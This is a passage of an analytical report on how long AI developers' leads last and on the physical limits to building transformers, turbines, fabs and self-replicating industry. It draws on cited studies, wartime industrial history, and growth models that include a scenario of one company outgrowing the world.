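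A reader of the article's LessWrong version objected that the result depended heavily on a few inefficient models, especially Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The reader argued that their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily match them. Without those models, the reader expected a rate similar to earlier estimates. A lead that comes mostly from spending more on training may therefore be easier to catch than one from better methods.

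Developers try to protect their methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid publishing information that could speed up other developers. Even so, the AI Futures Project thinks China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the trained model itself. A thief could use the recipe immediately but would still need chips to run it.

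Even a short lead could become valuable if AI made research much faster. If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer with a four-month lead has methods about 1.8 times as efficient as its rival's. If research ran five times as fast, the same lead would make them about 20 times as efficient. Rivals would have to copy new methods much faster than they do now to keep the gap from growing.

When methods do spread, they may help some developers more than others. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the developers with the most compute benefit most from each improvement. Others can reach existing capabilities more cheaply, but the largest developers use the same improvement to reach new ones first. Suppose a leader has 10 times its rival's compute and both improve their methods sixfold a year.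 The rival needs about 15 months to match what the leader can do today, and by then the leader's methods have also improved tenfold.

The advantage is larger for methods that work better at scale. In the Transformer experiments, a method known to both developers would have raised effective compute 28-fold for one with 100 times as much compute and sixfold for its rival, widening the gap between them almost fivefold. The leading American developers are much closer in compute than that. If the same pattern held, a developer with twice its rival's compute would gain only about 26% more from the new method.

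## Could advanced AI shorten the construction times?

Advanced AI could eventually shorten construction a great deal. Most of the wait for a transformer, a turbine or a new fab comes from queues, permits, training, and trial and error, and much less comes from physical processes that can't be sped up. At first, though, the work would depend on robots and factories that don't exist yet and that today's slow supply chains would have to produce.

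### What causes the delays

Buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer in 2025, but making one takes only about three months, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online series on how fast an automated economy could grow. The rest of the wait is mostly a queue behind other customers' orders, and a rich buyer can pay to skip some of it.

An AI system might draft an air permit application in an hour, but the agency could still take the full year the law allows to decide on it. Electricians and pipe fitters are in short supply because training them takes years. Capable robots could end those shortages, since anyone who has trained one robot can copy its software to the rest.

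The table below lists what could shorten each kind of project, and what would remain if all of it worked:

| Project | Money | Changes in law | AI planning | Robots | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Earlier delivery of transformers | Faster approvals and land rights | Grid studies | Line and substation work | Making and testing equipment |
| Gas plant | A better place in the turbine queue | Air permits, pipeline routes | Design and scheduling | Site work, turbine assembly | Casting blades, testing the plant |
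| Data center | More crews, factory-built modules | Zoning and power permits | Site choice, scheduling | Wiring and pipe fitting | Installing and testing equipment |
| Fab | Machines ordered early | Building permits | Finding the causes of defects | Construction, installing machines | Repeated test runs of wafers |

Because much of this work happens in parallel, using robots to fit out a data center in a month would not help its owner if the turbine still took five years.

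### Which minimums come from physics?

Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength. Builders can avoid most of that wait by bringing in slabs that have already hardened in a factory.

*The Universal Bottleneck* (Saville, 2026), an essay by the head of a manufacturing company, argues that other physical minimums are much longer. Saville thinks that even an effort like the Manhattan Project would need three to four years to expand transformer production, four to five for gas turbines, and five to seven to double the output of EUV lithography machines. His reasons include the 48 to 72 hours a single-crystal turbine blade takes to solidify and the weeks it takes to polish each EUV mirror.

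These processes are slow, but they don't explain delays of years. A foundry that needs three days per casting can run many furnaces side by side. Saville also says that new foundries spend two to three years reducing their rejection rates, a learning process that AI might speed up. The time for EUV may also be shorter, since ASML's planned expansion of 30% a year would double its capacity in a little over two and a half years.

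Wafers also spend most of their months in a fab waiting. Fabs measure their speed in days per mask layer (each pattern printed on the wafer), according to an article on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. One to two days is typical, and the best fabs have reached 0.8. A chip with 80 layers would take 64 days at that best rate and 160 days at two days per layer.

Wafers wait because fabs keep their expensive machines busy. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a job's total time at a machine, including the wait, is 1/(1 − *u*) times the processing time, where *u* is the share of time the machine is in use. That is twice the processing time at 50% use and ten times at 90%. A fab could finish each wafer sooner by starting fewer, but during a shortage its owner would rather have more chips.

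The Japanese startup Rapidus says it can cut the time to make a 2-nanometer wafer from the usual 120 days to 50, or to 15 for urgent orders (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Its machines process wafers one at a time instead of in batches. The fab hasn't started mass production, so these figures are still promises. If Rapidus can deliver the 15 days, at least seven-eighths of the usual time is due to present methods rather than physical limits.

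Tuning a new fab is harder to speed up because the steps have to happen in sequence. Engineers run wafers, identify what went wrong, adjust the machines and run more. If they had to wait for finished wafers each time, they could complete three rounds a year at 120 days per round, seven at 50 days and 24 at 15 days. In practice, they also test partly finished wafers and run several experiments at once. Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the time to reach a commercial yield at about a year for advanced processes, compared with three to six months for older ones. AI could reduce the number of rounds by helping engineers choose better adjustments, but they would still have to make wafers to learn whether an adjustment worked.

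### Building fast in wartime

During the Second World War, the United States built whole industries in a few years. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off about 90% of the US supply of natural rubber, so the US government paid for dozens of synthetic rubber plants. Their output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 800,000 in 1945. It grew about 3.2-fold a year, close to the tripling of the world's AI compute in 2025.

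Ford's Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan had a slower start. Construction began in spring 1941, and the first complete bomber came out in fall 1942. The plant didn't reach its peak rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944. As with a new fab, going from the first product to full output took about as long as getting the first product out.

The Manhattan Project had to build new kinds of plants. Nobody knew which way of enriching uranium would work best, so the project built plants for three. Work on the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee began in February 1943. Its first unit started that November, but short circuits in the magnets soon forced the operators to shut it down. Copper was scarce, so the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for the magnet coils. In Washington State, the first full-size plutonium reactor started up in September 1944, about a year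 after construction began.

AI companies already have more money than the Manhattan Project did. Saville puts the project's cost at about $30 billion in today's dollars, a twentieth of the $600 billion he expected companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. But they lack the government's power to take land, bypass permits and decide who gets scarce materials. In February 1942, the US government stopped civilian car production, which freed factories and workers for the war. Competing rubber companies also shared their patents and methods, which rival AI developers would be reluctant to do. A national AI project might get some of these advantages, but a private developer has to compete with everyone else for turbines and electricians.

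Government support hasn't made a modern fab that quick. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* gives the dates for the company's fab in Hokkaido:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Construction begins |
| December 2024 | The EUV machine arrives |
| April 2025 | The machine prints its first pattern |
| July 2025 | A prototype reaches the expected electrical performance |
| October 2027 to March 2028 | Planned start of mass production |
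| 2028 | Planned full volume |

Rapidus went from bare ground to a working prototype in 22 months, but mass production will take at least another 27. It had unusual help, including about $18 billion in planned government support and an IBM manufacturing process that more than 150 of its engineers went to New York to learn. When Tom's Hardware described the schedule, Rapidus still had no committed high-volume customer, so it had to secure one as well as finish the technical work.

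### Where software already saves time

The clearest gain so far is in grid studies. MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, used an automated system called SUGAR to repeat a study of a large group of power projects that had taken nearly two years by hand. The repeat took 10 days and gave largely similar results, according to a federal energy commissioner quoted in pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025). According to webinar answers from ESIG (2025), an energy research group, 99.2% of the results matched the earlier analysis.

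Faster calculations haven't yet sped up the queue. RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)* reported that MISO's 2022 and 2023 groups had fallen behind schedule again while MISO was moving to the automated process.

PJM is trying a different tool, HyperQ, which Google's Tapestry project developed to review application data. According to Utility Dive, Tapestry said it had cut some planning work in Chile from several days to a few hours, but PJM said it was too early to estimate its own gain. In *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026), PJM was still planning to evaluate the tool's effect.

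Faster studies could save at most about 15 months at PJM. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) gives averages of 120, 183 and 152 days for the main grid studies in the three phases of one group of applications. The total is a quarter of the five years a US power plant typically takes to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. Applicants would still need time to finance and build their projects, and utilities would still have to build the grid upgrades.

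In chipmaking, AI has produced much smaller gains under realistic conditions. In *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025) trained AI to choose which wafers each machine should process next. In a simulation based on data from a real fab, output rose by at most 1% and lateness fell by at most 4%. The gains were larger in simpler public models, probably because experts had already tuned the real fab's scheduling rules well.

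*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent gains in output and machine use in detailed simulations of industrial fabs. Neither study measured whether a working fab produced more chips.

AI may save more time in chip design. In a talk summary about Rapidus's approach, Ishimaru says a specialized chip takes about three years from concept to shipment, including nearly six months to make the wafer. Much of the remaining two and a half years or so goes to design and checking. Faster design would help a developer get better chips sooner, but it wouldn't speed up delivery of chips that are already designed.

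### How fast could machines build more machines?

If robots could do nearly all physical work, factories could make the robots that build more factories. In the Forethought paper on outgrowing the world, Davidson estimates that the world's physical capital (factories, machines, buildings and infrastructure) would then double in about a year. He thinks the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks as technology improves.

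Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar starting figure from US government tables that record what about 400 industries buy from one another. Aluminum smelters buy electricity and ore, for example, and aircraft makers buy aluminum. Binder combines these with tables of the buildings and equipment each industry uses to estimate how fast the whole network of industries could produce more of itself if machines did all the work and nobody consumed the output.

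*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the calculation in more detail. These doubling times assume that factories run around the clock, with breaks for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labor | 10 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 11 months |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 12 months |
| Plus construction delays | 14 months |
| Plus consumption by households | 26 months |

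Redesigning production for robots could cut the doubling time to four to eight months, even without new technology. Factories wouldn't need offices or parking lots, and vehicles wouldn't need cabs. Companies would also choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine built to last 30 years makes little sense when the economy doubles every year.

The first doubling would take longer than the next, because today's economy makes few machine tools relative to consumer goods and services. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy output couldn't double within two years of full automation. The first doubling would more likely take about four years, and the next about two more.

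Those figures leave out some of the delays that matter most to AI developers today. The version with redesigned factories excludes queues and assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay and that robots build factories in three to six months. The tables describe American industry in 2017, which could import its most advanced chips and chipmaking machines rather than learn to make them.

Construction delays become more important as machines get better at making machines. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate *g* satisfies

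g = p × e^(−gL)

where *p* is the growth rate with no delay and *L* is the delay in years before new capital starts producing. With *p* at 0.79 a year, the figure for round-the-clock production with priced robots, and then at ten times that, the doubling times are:

| Delay | Today's production methods | Ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 12 months | 2.5 months |
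| 1 year | 17 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |

A tenfold gain in productivity makes the economy double ten times as fast if there is no construction delay, but less than three times as fast if there is a two-year delay. An AI that invented much better factories would therefore still have to find a way to build them quickly.

### Could one company outgrow the rest of the world?

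Davidson works through an extreme case of this kind of growth. A company first gets far ahead in AI software and uses its lead to gain a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by buying most of the compute or sabotaging rivals. It then acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before another company catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

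That is more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital in the rest of the world. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2.5 months | $12 trillion | 1.8 years |
| 4 months | $4.8 trillion | 2.9 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

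In the model above, a three-month construction delay lengthens the doubling time from one month to 2.5 months. Even that delay would leave the company with capital equal to only 3% of the rest of the world's when its monopoly ended. The table assumes that everyone else's capital stays the same, so the real target would probably be higher.

Davidson called the scenario plausible but unlikely. He said he would bet against monthly doubling soon after AI reached human level, and he called the initial $1 trillion a generous assumption. Governments would also have strong security reasons to stop a company from gaining that much industrial power. He later added a note saying the company would probably have much better AI by then, because rapid software progress would come first, so he now finds it more plausible that physical capital could double fast enough. His revised case depends on the software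 feedback loop, to which he gave a 10% to 40% chance.

Raw materials probably wouldn't prevent yearly doubling. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of US output, so even much costlier mining would slow growth only a little. Oil is the main exception, because building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half at projected 2030 costs.

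Doubling every month would be much harder. The company would need more steel, copper and concrete than the world's existing capital stock contains, half of it in the last month. It would have to buy these materials from other people's mines and factories, or build its own mines and factories in weeks.

Land would become a problem later. If solar panels produced as much per acre as they do in sunny parts of the United States, doubling the world's electricity supply with solar alone would take about 140,000 square miles, a little less than the area of Montana. After six doublings, the panels would cover an area about the size of North America. Long before then, the company would need permission from the people and governments that control the land.

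A further objection is that no machine in these calculations copies itself. A robot needs motors, chips and metal from many factories, and a single missing part can hold up the rest. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This reply works for tasks people can learn quickly, but extra workers would do little to make up for a missing EUV machine. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to very fast growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but left physical bottlenecks and regulation as open questions.

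Chips would be an especially awkward bottleneck, because every new robot would need them. If ASML's output still grew 30% a year, a company that doubled its robots every month would soon run out of chips for them. ASML and TSMC could also demand a large share of the profits for their help, or wait a few months and sell to a rival.
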